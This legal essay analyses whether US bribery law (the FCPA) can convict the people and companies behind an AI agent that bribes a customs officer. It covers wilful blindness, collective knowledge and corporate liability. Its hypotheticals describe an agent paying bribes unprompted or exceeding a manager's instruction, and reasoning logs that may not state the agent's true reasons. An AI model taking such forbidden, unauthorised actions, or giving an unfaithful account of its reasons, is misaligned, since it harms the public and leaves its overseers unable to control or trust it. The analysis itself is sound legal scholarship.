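The third premise is a claim about facts, and investigators would have to check it. One way to do so comes from *Operational Agency*, in which Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's observable features as evidence about the humans whose choices shaped it. The goals that people built into the system stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight, and its safeguards show how much care people took. They call this a legal fiction, but it doesn't make the AI system a person.

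Applying the method to the importer's case might show that the bribe was prompted after all. The agent's standing instructions might include a line about treating officials' requests for money as a normal cost of business, and whoever wrote that line would have to explain it.

If the only instruction was to keep duty costs low, the method finds much less evidence of corrupt intent. Mukherjee and Chang contrast a system that rewards getting round copyright protections, which is direct evidence of intent to infringe, with one told to maximise user engagement at all costs, which suggests recklessness or negligence. Keeping duty low is a more ordinary goal than either. Giving that goal to an agent with an unrestricted payment tool may be careless, but it does not show corrupt intent. Mukherjee and Chang accept that in some cases no one will be at fault, because a reasonable developer could not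 have predicted the behaviour and weak safeguards did not enable it.

The developer in the example can't claim complete ignorance, because its model paid bribes in two of 100 tests. But knowing that a model sometimes pays bribes is different from wanting a customs officer to misuse his position. Instead of focusing on the payment, Gervais and Nay would ask whether the humans who earlier decided to release or deploy the system were reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They argue that as evidence about AI agents accumulates, companies will find it harder to deny that they knew the risks. This is a sensible account of what a developer or deployer might have done wrong, but recklessness alone does not satisfy the FCPA.

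A fatal crash in 2018 shows why the definition of the offence matters. Mukherjee and Chang describe how an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Endangerment punishes people for creating a risk, so prosecutors did not have to show that the driver wanted to hurt anyone. The FCPA's bribery provisions contain no equivalent offence for a manager who carelessly lets an AI agent pay a bribe.

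In the unprompted case, the officer who took the money probably did have a corrupt purpose. The web page for DOJ's *FCPA Resource Guide* describes a 2024 law that punishes foreign officials who demand or accept bribes from certain people and companies. US prosecutors might therefore have a case against the officer even if they had none against anyone on the paying side. But the officer's guilt would not prove that anyone at the importer had corrupt intent.

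### What a reasoning log proves

Peterson and Nolette also argue that even if the law treated an AI agent as capable of intent, nobody could establish what it intended, because its decisions are mostly opaque. This seems too pessimistic about agents that write out their reasoning before they act, as those in several of the simulations did, because the scaffold can store that text. Suppose the log shows that the importer's agent compared the $8,000 payment with the $60,000 saving, noted that bribing officials is illegal, and concluded that the risk of detection was low. If a human clerk had written this, it would be nearly enough to prove both corrupt intent and wilfulness.

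A written log proves less about an AI agent than about a person, because the reasons in it may not be what drove the action. A language model generates its reasoning in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the logged reasons caused the payment. The model may have produced a calculation because texts about bribery often contain one, or left out something that mattered more. For the same reason, a log that never mentions bribery does not show that the payment was innocent.

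Investigators could partly check this by rerunning the agent with different facts. The calculation in the log probably influenced the payment if the agent stopped paying when the saving fell to $5,000 or when an audit became likely, and probably didn't if the agent paid regardless. This test would be closer to the kind of evidence that Gervais and Nay favour, since it relies on what the agent does.

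But the agent will not be on trial, so the log matters more as evidence about the humans. If the agent wrote the entry seconds before the payment and nobody opened the file, the entry is no evidence that anyone at the importer wanted the bribe. If a manager read it and let the agent carry on, it is strong evidence against that manager over any later bribes. A manager who reads that the agent is considering a bribe has been warned, even if the log is wrong about the agent's reasons.

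Mukherjee and Chang would go further and treat a developer as having constructive knowledge of any risk that its system's own logs identified, meaning that the developer ought to have known of it. They compare such logs to the internal documents that courts use in product liability cases, such as Ford's cost-benefit analyses of the Pinto. The comparison is imperfect because Ford's own staff produced those analyses, whereas possibly no human has read the importer's log, and the developer may have no access to it. Constructive knowledge also suits a negligence claim better than a bribery charge, because proving that someone should have read a log does not prove that they wanted an officer to misuse his position.

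### Acting through an innocent agent

Under the long-standing criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone who doesn't know what is going on counts as the perpetrator. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the old English case of *Saunders & Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. She knew nothing about the poison, and the court convicted Saunders of the murder. Under a similar rule in US federal law, anyone who wilfully causes an innocent intermediary to commit a crime is punishable as if they had committed it themselves. Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent, because it can carry out a complicated plan but cannot be guilty.

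This doctrine resolves the case in which the manager told the agent to pay the bribe. The manager wanted the officer to misuse his position and used software to bring that about, so a court would not have to decide whether the software intended anything. The manager could not avoid liability by pointing out that the agent chose the amount or wording of the offer. Prosecutors may not need the doctrine, since the FCPA also bans authorising a bribe, but they would still have to prove that the manager knew the conduct was unlawful.

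Liability is harder to determine when the agent goes beyond a dishonest order. Suppose a manager tells it to pay an officer $200 to schedule an inspection sooner, which the FCPA permits but British law does not, and the agent instead pays $8,000 for a false classification. Krook argues that a user who intends one crime is generally responsible for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. But this argument relies on a 1985 decision whose approach the UK Supreme Court abandoned in 2016. In England, foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent. A manager who knew that the agent tended to exceed its instructions would be in a weak position, but prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that the manager intended the larger bribe.

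In the unprompted case, innocent agency doesn't help the prosecution. The doctrine attributes the agent's act to whoever had the guilty mind, so someone must have had one. Saunders was guilty because he had deliberately poisoned the apple. If the apple had been poisonous by accident, his wife's innocence would not have made him a murderer.

Krook's own scenarios are about AI agents that hire people, through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, to do things that software can't. In the scenario closest to the unprompted case, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so Krook finds neither liable. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. In a second scenario, the user orders a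 crime and is plainly guilty, like the manager in the instructed case. The remaining three mostly make it harder to find out who intended what, because they involve an anonymous user, a group of users, and a chain of AI agents that instruct each other.

For each of the five scenarios, Krook considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker, which gives 20 outcomes. Only one is a clear case of liability. Ten depend on what somebody knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent, and in nine Krook finds no liability. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which could not be liable in any scenario. It also counts every innocent participant as a gap, although the law has not failed when one participant in a crime is guilty and the other three are innocent.

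The customs broker knew that the money was for the officer, so the broker had a corrupt purpose even though the instruction came from software. As Krook explains, a person who knowingly carries out a crime can be guilty even if whoever set the task cannot be. The third premise of the gap argument is therefore false in the broker case, although this does not yet show that the broker's guilt extends to the importer. If the AI agent had instead hired a courier to deliver a sealed envelope of cash, the courier would have been an innocent agent. Prosecutors would then have to look for a guilty mind in the AI agent or in the people behind it, who may or may not have suspected what it was doing.

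## What the people involved must have known

Someone who only suspects a bribe can still be guilty of bribery, particularly when the money passes through a third party. The FCPA bans giving anything of value to "any person, while knowing" that all or part of it will go to a foreign official. The 1977 text also covered payers who had "reason to know" this, but in 1988 Congress removed those words and defined "knowing" instead.

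### Payments through a third party

In simplified form, the definition says that a person knows that money will reach an official if they:

- are aware that this is substantially certain to happen,
- firmly believe that it is, or
- are aware of a high probability that it will, unless they actually believe that it won't.

Under the statutory wording quoted in Jenner & Block's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the exception for an actual belief does not require the belief to be reasonable. A manager who sincerely thinks that software can't pay bribes, perhaps after reading in the builder's brochure that its agent obeys the law, does not "know" about a bribe even if the signs were obvious to everyone else. But a jury doesn't have to accept that the manager really believed this.

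The clause doesn't fit a payment that goes only through software. When the importer's AI agent wires $8,000 straight to the customs officer, no person receives the money on the way. The general definition of "person" in federal statutes lists individuals, companies and similar bodies, and nothing in it suggests that software counts. This gap matters less because the FCPA separately bans paying an official directly and authorising such a payment. But prosecutors could not rely on the clause's definition of knowing, and would have to show that somebody corruptly made or authorised the payment. Jenner & Block note that authorisation can be implicit, although there is little case law. A manager who sees the agent paying officers and lets it carry on may have authorised the next payment.

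The clause fits the broker case, because the importer's money goes to a person, the broker, who passes it on. But there may be no human at the importer who knew this, since only the AI agent dealt with the broker. Suppose the broker normally charges $1,500 but this time sends an invoice for $9,500, including $8,000 for "special handling", and a manager has to approve it. Jenner & Block list vaguely defined services among the warning signs, along with unusual payment channels and an official who insists on a particular intermediary. If the manager realises that the $8,000 is probably for the officer and approves the invoice anyway, the manager has the knowledge that the clause requires, even though software chose the broker. If the agent pays the invoice itself and nobody looks at it, no one at the importer has that knowledge.

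Prosecutors must prove corrupt intent as well as knowledge of where the money would go. A jury may infer that intent if someone knowingly paid for a favour.

### Wilful blindness

The best-known FCPA case about suspicion concerns Frederic Bourke, co-founder of the accessories company Dooney & Bourke. Starting in 1998, his investment vehicle put about $8 million into a venture run by Viktor Kozeny, who hoped to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company and was bribing officials to privatise it. The privatisation never happened. A jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of lying to the FBI, and the Second Circuit upheld both convictions in *USA v. Bourke* (2011).

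Prosecutors mainly argued that Bourke knew about the bribes. Kozeny's lawyer testified that he had explained the scheme to Bourke on a walk in Baku. But the trial judge also allowed the jury to convict if Bourke had consciously avoided finding out, and the appeals court thought there was ample evidence for this:

- He knew that corruption was widespread in Azerbaijan and that Kozeny had the nickname "Pirate of Prague".
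- He helped to form separate American companies to shield US investors from liability, and joined their boards instead of the main company's.
- In a recorded call with a fellow investor and their lawyers, he asked what they would do if somebody at dinner mentioned paying off an official.
- A lawyer who investigated the venture for another investor, with access to one of the same sources, spotted a possible FCPA problem and called it a dumb investment.

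The judges considered the call the strongest evidence, although it took place in May 1999, months after Kozeny had given up on the purchase.

The trial judge told jurors that they could treat Bourke as knowing about the bribes if he suspected them, realised they were highly probable, and avoided confirming them so that he could deny knowledge, but not if he was merely careless. The verdict does not show whether the jurors found that he knew or that he avoided knowing, so the case is better authority for the test than for how much evidence is needed to meet it. Bourke was also convicted of conspiracy, which requires an agreement between at least two people, so the charge would not fit a manager who acted only with an AI agent.

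The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in the same year in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (full text on FindLaw), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied everything but the cosmetic features of an SEB fryer, and had hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lower court held Pentalpha liable for "deliberate indifference to a known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court found this test too loose and held that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha still lost, because the justices could see no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to plead ignorance later.

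Pentalpha plainly took a deliberate action, but it is less clear whether simply not looking would count as wilful blindness. Under an opinion in *United States v. Fofanah*, another Second Circuit case, "deliberately" describes a state of mind and no affirmative act is required, but failing to try hard enough to learn the truth isn't sufficient. On that view, a manager who leaves the AI agent's payment log closed because they think it probably contains bribes is wilfully blind, but one who just never gets round to opening it is not. A stricter reading of *Global-Tech* would also require an affirmative act, such as switching off an alert.

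Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also objected that the Court seemed to approve the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge without having heard from criminal defence lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* similarly says that the ruling may set the standard for all such crimes. Kennedy's first two objections have less force against the FCPA's third-party clause, because Congress wrote "high probability" into the definition of knowledge and exempted people who actually believe otherwise.

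The customs examples below show how wilful blindness differs from the mental states on either side of it. In each one, a manager at the importer deals with a human broker.

| Mental state | What it means | Customs example | Enough for "knowing"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | The manager asks the broker to pay the officer for a false classification | Yes |
| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | The manager doesn't care how the shipment clears, but approves the invoice after the broker explains who the $8,000 is for | Yes |
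| Wilful blindness | Believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation | The manager thinks the fee is probably a bribe and asks the broker to stop itemising invoices | Yes |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk | The manager has heard that some brokers at the port pay officers, and lets the AI agent hire one without any checks | No |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The manager approves the $9,500 invoice without reading it | No |

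For AI agents, the distinction between recklessness and wilful blindness probably matters most. People who deploy an agent will often know that it could misbehave, but far fewer will believe that it probably is misbehaving and deliberately avoid finding out.

### Two bribes in 100 tests

The developer's position is harder to classify. If its model's true rate of bribery is the 2% seen in testing, and each shipment is independent, the chance of at least one bribe in *n* shipments is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is just over half for 35 shipments, 95% for 149 and more than 99.99% for 500. Even if the true rate were only 0.2%, there would be a 63% chance of a bribe in 500 shipments, and near certainty once ten importers had each handled 500. Bribes would probably cluster at ports where officers ask for money, so the figures would differ in practice. When it releases the model, the developer can therefore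 be practically sure that some customer's agent will pay a bribe, even though a bribe on any particular shipment is very unlikely.

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this statistical knowledge and contrasts it with individualised knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder has statistical knowledge when starting a large project expecting that a few workers will die in accidents, and individualised knowledge when setting off a blast while aware that a worker is standing next to the charge. Simons observes that the law and ordinary moral judgement usually treat the builder as much less culpable in the first case, although defining knowledge as near certainty seems to cover both.

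There is a reasonable case that the developer knows. The FCPA's definition of knowing includes awareness that a result is "substantially certain to occur", and it doesn't require the person to know when or where. Criminal law does not usually excuse people because they couldn't identify the victim. Someone who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf can be a murderer without knowing who will buy it. The developer also earns money from every deployment, including the ones that go wrong.

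But the poisoned bottle is a weak comparison. Putting it on the shelf is a single act that will very likely kill someone, whereas the developer's near certainty comes from adding up many uses that are each unlikely to cause a bribe. Simons sees this aggregation as the central difficulty. If near certainty across a whole business counted as knowledge, carmakers and hospitals would knowingly kill people every year, simply because they are large. A developer with one small customer would be reckless at most, while one that sold the same model to 1,000 importers would have committed a crime that requires knowledge. The larger developer may well do more harm, but its attitude to any given bribe is the same.

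The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute, recommends treating near certainty as intent only when the harm will fall on a particular victim or on a small class of people in a localised area. Bribery law has not adopted this test, but by analogy, a deployer that expected about ten bribes among its own 500 shipments would be closer to knowing about the bribes than a developer that expected some bribes somewhere in the world.

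The wording of the FCPA's third-party clause seems to clear the developer. It requires the payer to know that the money will reach an official. The developer hands over no money, and a 2% chance is not a "high probability" for any payment the importer makes. Statistical knowledge fits recklessness much better, and prosecutors have used it that way. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* recounts how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted Ford, even though the charge required only recklessness, a lesser mental state than knowledge.

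Breaking down a statistic can turn it into individualised knowledge. Suppose an officer asked for money in only four of the developer's 100 tests, and both bribes occurred in those four. The overall rate would still be 2%, but the model would have paid in half the tests where an officer asked. With only four such tests, the true rate could be almost anything from 7% to 93%. If an importer's manager had seen this breakdown and then learned that an officer at the port had asked the agent for $8,000, the manager would have good reason to think a bribe quite likely, though the developer would still know nothing about that officer.

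### Facts spread over several employees

In a large company, several people may each know one fact that looks harmless on its own. One clerk at the importer might know that the broker's fee rose by $8,000, another that the officer recommended the broker, and a third that the shipment's classification was wrong. None of them suspects a bribe, but anyone who knew all three facts would.

The doctrine of collective knowledge would add these pieces together. Its main source is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had a duty to report cash transactions above $10,000. It did not report 31 such withdrawals by one customer, who each time presented two to four cheques for less than $10,000 each. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew within their jobs, taken together. If three employees each knew a different part of the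 reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court called this instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide up their work and the information that goes with it.

The case doesn't show that a company can be convicted on scattered innocent facts alone, because there was plenty of other evidence. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". Three lawyers at Covington & Burling, which defends companies, conclude in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) that the court seems to have relied on Murphy's state of mind in the end. That reading is plausible, though the jury's acquittal of Murphy on a charge of helping to break the law counts slightly against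 it.

An excerpt from the law review article *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes the doctrine as widely adopted but not often used. Later courts have mostly refused to extend it from knowledge to intent:

- In *LBS Bank* (1990), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania accepted that employees' knowledge adds up but said that specific intent does not.
- In *Science Applications International* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected an instruction that would have let the government prove a guilty state of mind from "scraps of innocent knowledge", as Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) reports.
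- In the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety, a judge in California refused in 2015 to dismiss charges after prosecutors had told the grand jury to look at all the employees together. But he later told the trial jury that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee did.

Nyquist and colleagues add that the cases most favourable to prosecutors, several of them about trucking companies, had three things in common. The company had a specific regulatory duty, courts read "wilfully" to include indifference to that duty, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard. An FCPA bribery charge lacks the first two, because the law bans a payment rather than imposing a duty to report, and "corruptly" requires a purpose. Combining what the three clerks knew might show that the importer knew where the $8,000 went, but not that anyone wanted the officer to misuse his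 position.

The Justice Department has also lost interest in the theory. Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said in June 2025 that FCPA enforcement should focus on misconduct by individuals and not on collective knowledge. This is a policy rather than a rule of law, so a later administration could reverse it before the time limit for charging a 2026 bribe runs out.

### Test reports, system cards and logs

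With an AI agent, the missing facts may be in a log that nobody has opened rather than in a clerk's head. Under the jury instruction in *Bank of New England*, a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. That sum doesn't include the contents of an unread log, because the agent is neither an employee nor a person.

One can argue that the doctrine should also cover facts held by an AI agent. The First Circuit worried that a company could plead innocence because no single employee had put the facts together. If an importer replaced its three clerks with one AI agent, the agent would have all the facts, yet the importer would legally know less than before. However, companies store enormous amounts of data that nobody reads, and treating all of it as known would make them responsible for facts that no human had a real chance to notice.

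A more modest approach treats documents as evidence of what particular people knew. In *Bank of New England*, the prosecution used a memo, sent to all branch managers and head tellers, on reportable transactions. Similarly, an alert in a manager's inbox is some evidence that the manager knew about a suspicious payment, and a record that the manager opened the alert is much better evidence. An entry in a database that only the builder's engineers can search is almost no evidence of what the manager knew.

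The trial judge in that case also let the jury convict the bank for "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, and told jurors to consider how well it had informed and checked its staff. Unread logs would be good evidence of such indifference if the importer had been told that they contained warnings. But the judge's approach depended on a reporting law under which indifference could amount to wilfulness, so indifference would not prove a corrupt payment.

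Courts that reject collective knowledge have still been reluctant to protect companies that deliberately divide up information, according to Nyquist and colleagues. If the importer automatically deleted its logs after a day because a manager feared what was in them, that would look like wilful blindness by the manager. It would look different if the company deleted all its logs on the same schedule to save storage costs. The article *Functional Corporate Knowledge* points out that ordinary corporate liability already gives companies a reason to keep employees from learning too much.

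The developer's internal test report also shows what its test team knew before release. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. If a card mentions two bribes in 100 customs tasks, a builder or deployer who reads it knows about that risk. A general statement that the model may act in unexpected ways is much weaker notice, since it would be true of almost any model. The bribery figures could also help a defendant, because a manager might read that 98 tests went well and sincerely conclude that bribery wouldn't be a problem.

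Just Security suggests that criminal liability for a technology's creators may depend on how predictable the specific harm was and how they responded to warnings. It compares Ford with Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated advice to muzzle them. The state's supreme court held that she could be guilty of murder if she was aware that she was endangering another person's life. Those incidents, all with the same two dogs, were a far more specific warning than a 2% failure rate in a simulation. Conscious disregard of a danger, which was enough for Knoller's crime, is also not enough for FCPA bribery.

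### The manager, the engineer and the test team

The table shows how these standards apply to one person or team at each company if the builder's engineer gave the agent a payment tool that can send $8,000 without approval and only the developer's test team has seen the test report.

| Version | Importer's manager | Builder's engineer | Developer's test team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Purpose | No knowledge of the bribe | Statistical knowledge only |
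| Ignored warnings | Wilful blindness or recklessness, depending on what the manager believed | No knowledge, unless the alerts also went to the builder | Statistical knowledge only |
| Unprompted | Negligence at most | Negligence at most | Statistical knowledge only |
| Broker | Knowledge or wilful blindness if the manager saw through the invoice, otherwise negligence at most | No knowledge of the bribe | Statistical knowledge only |

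The outcome is least certain in the ignored-warnings case. Switching off the alerts was deliberate, so the argument would be about what the manager believed at the time. If only three of the last 200 alerts had been real problems, the manager could credibly call them a nuisance. That explanation would be hard to believe if the alerts had named customs officers as recipients of the payments. A message such as "I don't want to see these any more", sent just after an alert about an officer, would come close to the evidence against Bourke. Having replaced the alerts with some other check would help the manager, because people who want to stay ignorant don't usually do that.

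Even a wilfully blind manager might not be guilty of bribery, because the agent paid the officer directly and the third-party clause doesn't apply. Prosecutors would have to argue that the manager implicitly authorised further bribes by switching off the alerts, and did so to keep getting the lower duty. A jury could infer that, but the inference is harder to draw than in the broker case.

The engineer's legal position depends on what the developer and the importer pass on. An engineer who has read about the two test bribes and still leaves the payment tool unrestricted is arguably reckless. An engineer who sees that the alerts concern payments to officers, and then turns them off at the manager's request, has information about a particular customer and may also be wilfully blind.

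The test team's entries are all the same because its knowledge dates from before the release. It knew how often the model paid bribes in tests but had never heard of the importer. If the developer monitored its customers' use of the model, and an employee read a transcript of the importer's agent haggling with the officer, that employee would know about a specific bribe, possibly before anyone at the importer did. The employee would be guilty only if they also did something to help it happen.

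## When an AI agent's act counts as the company's crime

A company has no mind of its own, so US courts convict one by attributing to it a crime that a person committed while working for it. This rule is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is harsh on companies with human staff, much harsher than the British approach, which attributes most crimes to companies through their senior managers. But it may be lenient on a company whose AI agent pays a bribe, because there may be no crime by a person to attribute to it.

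### The rule for human staff

The leading case is *New York Central v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1909. A railway's traffic managers had broken federal law by giving secret rebates on sugar shipments from New York to Detroit. The railway argued that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court upheld a fine of $108,000. It reasoned that a corporation can act only through its agents and officers and profits from what they do, so exempting it would remove the only effective way to control such conduct. The law on rebates expressly made an agent's act the railway's act, but later courts applied the same rule to federal criminal laws without that wording.

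Bruce and Simeone (2025), in *Anti-Corruption 2025*, set out the modern test as it applies to bribery. A company is criminally liable if:

1. an employee or legal agent commits a crime,
2. the act falls within that person's role, and
3. the person intends it, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The guilty person can be a junior employee or an outside contractor, and the company can be liable even if no court convicts that person.

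Telling staff to obey the law is no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), several hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers who contributed to an association that promoted the city for conventions. The purchasing agent at the Hilton threatened to stop buying from a supplier that hadn't paid. He admitted that this was against company policy and that his managers had twice told him not to take part in the boycott. He said he had acted out of anger at the supplier's representative. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Hilton's conviction. It reasoned that a company can't escape liability by issuing general instructions without enforcing them in a way that matches the risk. *Hilton* was an antitrust case, but courts have followed it for other crimes.

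If a human clerk at the importer had paid the customs officer $8,000, the importer would very probably be guilty, even if the staff handbook banned bribery and the clerk's manager had repeated the ban that morning.

### Where an AI agent breaks the test

The AI agent easily meets the requirements about role and benefit. The importer deployed it to clear goods through customs, and it paid the officer for that purpose. The importer kept the $52,000. An AI agent is arguably a simpler case than a human employee, who might take a cut of the bribe or want a bonus. The third requirement concerns what the employee intended, and it is unclear whether software intends anything, but the agent was at least pursuing a goal that the importer had given it.

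The first requirement is the difficult one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on acting for others, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A person in this sense must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. The commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

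The Restatement is not legislation, and a court could decide that it was not written with today's AI agents in mind. Even then, respondeat superior would not make the company guilty of a bribe that nobody prompted, because the doctrine passes a person's guilt on to the company, and here no person is guilty. Even a human employee who delivers an envelope of cash without knowing it is a bribe does not make the company guilty.

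The reasoning in *New York Central* can support either side. The Court assumed that a corporation can act only through people, which was true in 1909, but the importer can now pay a customs officer without any person deciding to. A prosecutor would argue that the Court's worry about leaving corporations beyond control applies even more strongly to a company that has automated the work. A defence lawyer would answer that the Court allowed punishment because of "the knowledge and intent of its agents", and that the importer had no agent with either. The defence lawyer's reading of the case is probably better, though the prosecutor has the better argument for changing the law.

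### A guilty supervisor or a guilty broker

One way to convict the importer is to prove that a human is guilty of the bribery. If a manager ordered the bribe, or saw the AI agent paying officers and authorised it to continue, the manager committed a crime within their role and for the importer's benefit, so the agent's legal status is irrelevant.

The best objection to relying on supervisors' guilt to convict a company is that this works worst where supervision is weakest. An importer with 50 customs clerks can be made guilty by any of them. If it replaces them with an AI agent and one manager, only the manager can make it guilty, and a manager overseeing the work of 50 clerks is less likely to notice a bribe. Prosecutors can still argue wilful blindness if the manager deliberately avoided finding out, but not if the manager was just too busy. The company may then pay more bribes with less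 risk of prosecution.

In the broker case, the guilty human is the broker, who is outside the company and knew that the $8,000 was for the officer. Clearing the importer's goods was the broker's job, and the lower duty benefited the importer. If the broker was the importer's legal agent, the importer could be guilty even though none of its own staff knew anything. After *Hilton*, a ban on bribery in the broker's contract wouldn't change that.

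The importer would therefore argue that the broker was not its legal agent, because no human at the importer agreed to the arrangement. This argument is fairly weak. Companies routinely agree to things through software, and the federal law on electronic signatures recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agents' actions are legally attributable to the party concerned. A human may also have signed a power of attorney, which customs brokers often need before they can file papers for an importer.

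The importer has a better argument that it did not control the broker. A legal agent acts subject to the other party's control, whereas a broker who serves 100 importers and decides alone how to clear their goods looks more like an independent business. Prosecutors would have to show that the importer could direct how the broker did the work. Detailed messages from the AI agent might help them, if a court accepted that they came from the importer.

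The result is also somewhat arbitrary. The importer may be guilty of nothing if its AI agent wires $8,000 directly to the officer, but may be guilty of a crime if the agent sends the money through a corrupt broker, even though the importer's staff did and knew exactly the same in both cases. A company already risks conviction when a human clerk innocently hires a broker who turns out to pay bribes, so the odd result is that the importer may escape liability when the agent pays the officer directly.

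### Treating the AI agent as an employee

Some scholars would treat AI systems as employees. Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior* describes Mihailis Diamantis's "Labor Model", which applies where a company has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The algorithm need not be conscious or a legal person. Diamantis's supporters can point out that courts find that companies knew or intended things, even though companies have no minds either. Anat Lior has proposed a similar analogy, mainly to make companies pay for injuries their AI systems cause.

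The importer would probably meet Diamantis's conditions. It sets the agent's goal, can restrict the agent's payments or switch it off, and keeps the savings. But the builder and developer also have some control and earn fees. Unlike a human clerk, who usually has one employer, this agent might have three, so Diamantis's approach would need a way to choose among them or divide the blame.

A more serious objection is that calling the AI agent an employee does not give it a guilty mind. A court would also have to find that the agent itself acted corruptly, and even Gervais and Nay, who accept that AI agents can have a kind of legal intent, deny that they can have criminal intent. The analogy works better for injuries, Lior's main concern, because an employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness, which a court can judge by comparing conduct with a standard.

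Brady also finds it misleading to picture an AI system as a rogue employee, because the system doesn't intend to benefit its company in the human sense and its conduct reflects the company's design. Brady would instead treat AI as part of the company and include it when courts add up what the company knows. But few deployers design their AI agents. The importer may have bought its agent ready-made, and neither the builder nor the developer wanted it to pay bribes. Adding the agent's logs to the company's knowledge also wouldn't establish intent, since courts have mostly refused to construct intent from combined knowledge.

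Brady supports a broad view of employment with *Barfield*, a 2008 overtime pay case that looked at the economic reality of a working relationship. Courts read "employee" broadly in such cases to protect workers. That reason doesn't apply when the effect of a broad reading is to convict someone.

### Treating the AI agent as a tool

The remaining option is to say that the importer paid the bribe itself, using software as a tool. This avoids having to decide whether the AI agent is anybody's employee, and it fits how the Restatement treats computer programs.

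It also has some support from a recent case. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 it won an order that kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and this law.

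The hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with help from the Assistant, and that Perplexity does not.

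The opinion, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. The judges cited the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, whose definition of "whoever" lists individuals and various kinds of company. The general federal definition is much the same. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

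In a bribery case, the ruling helps prosecutors prove the act. If a person who uses an AI agent to visit a website is the one who visits it, then a company that uses an AI agent to send money is arguably the one that sends it. The importer could not easily claim that someone else paid the $8,000.

The ruling helps much less with intent. The users in *Amazon v. Perplexity* had asked the Assistant to shop on Amazon, so nobody doubted that they meant to go there. During oral argument Judge John Hinderaker asked "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia, but the court could decide the case without an answer. The unprompted case is more like one where a user asks for a cheap toaster and the Assistant breaks into another customer's account to use their discount. The ruling does not settle whether that user would have "intentionally" accessed the other account.

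Parts of the reasoning favour the importer. A court that won't count software as "whoever" is unlikely to count it as an "agent" in the FCPA's list of payers, or as an employee with a guilty mind. The rule of lenity would also apply to the FCPA because it is a criminal statute. And the judges expressly limited their decision to access under the hacking law, on the facts before them. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims.

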